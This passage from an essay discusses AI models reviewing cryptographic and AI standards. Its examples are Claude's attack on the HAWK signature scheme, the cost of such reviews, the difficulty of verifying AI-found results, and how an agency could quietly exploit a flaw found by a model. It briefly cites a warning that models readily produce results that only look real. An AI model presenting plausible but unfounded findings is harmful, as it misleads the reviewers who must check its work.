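It is less clear how much the AI contributed that people would not soon have found themselves. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers had already come within one modest step of the attack. Someone else reached similar results later that week, though this is weaker evidence if they already knew that an attack existed. Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) says that Claude used well-known tools but applied them more thoroughly. People were also finding other flaws. Dao's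 *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (2026) showed that HAWK lacked some additional protections its designers had claimed, because its reference program hardly checked whether a key was valid.

### What AI reviewers change

The HAWK attack cost about $100,000, or 1% of the $10 million that the NSA reportedly agreed to pay RSA. At that price, a standards body could commission a serious attack on every candidate before approving it. Smaller organisations could also use AI models to read long drafts they lack the staff to study.

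Checking the results may take longer than producing them. In a second project, Claude took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Green warns that models are even better at producing results that only look real. A standards body that promises to answer every comment, as NIST planned to do, could receive far more plausible objections than its staff can check.

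Flaws in an AI standard are often harder to confirm than a working attack on a cipher. No program can prove that a phrase such as "acceptable risk" is too vague. But a reviewer could build a system that meets every written requirement and still treats one group unfairly, and the committee could test that system for itself.

AI reviewers would have helped less with Dual EC, because the committee already knew about the possible backdoor and did not take it seriously. Reviewers also need access to the drafts, and JTC 21 restricted that access for years. AI standards will affect the companies that own the strongest models, so a committee would be wise to use models from several of these companies and publish the findings.

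Anthropic told HAWK's designers what it had found. An intelligence agency with an equally capable model could find a similar flaw, keep it secret and support the standard. It would not have to propose suspicious constants or pay anyone to adopt them.
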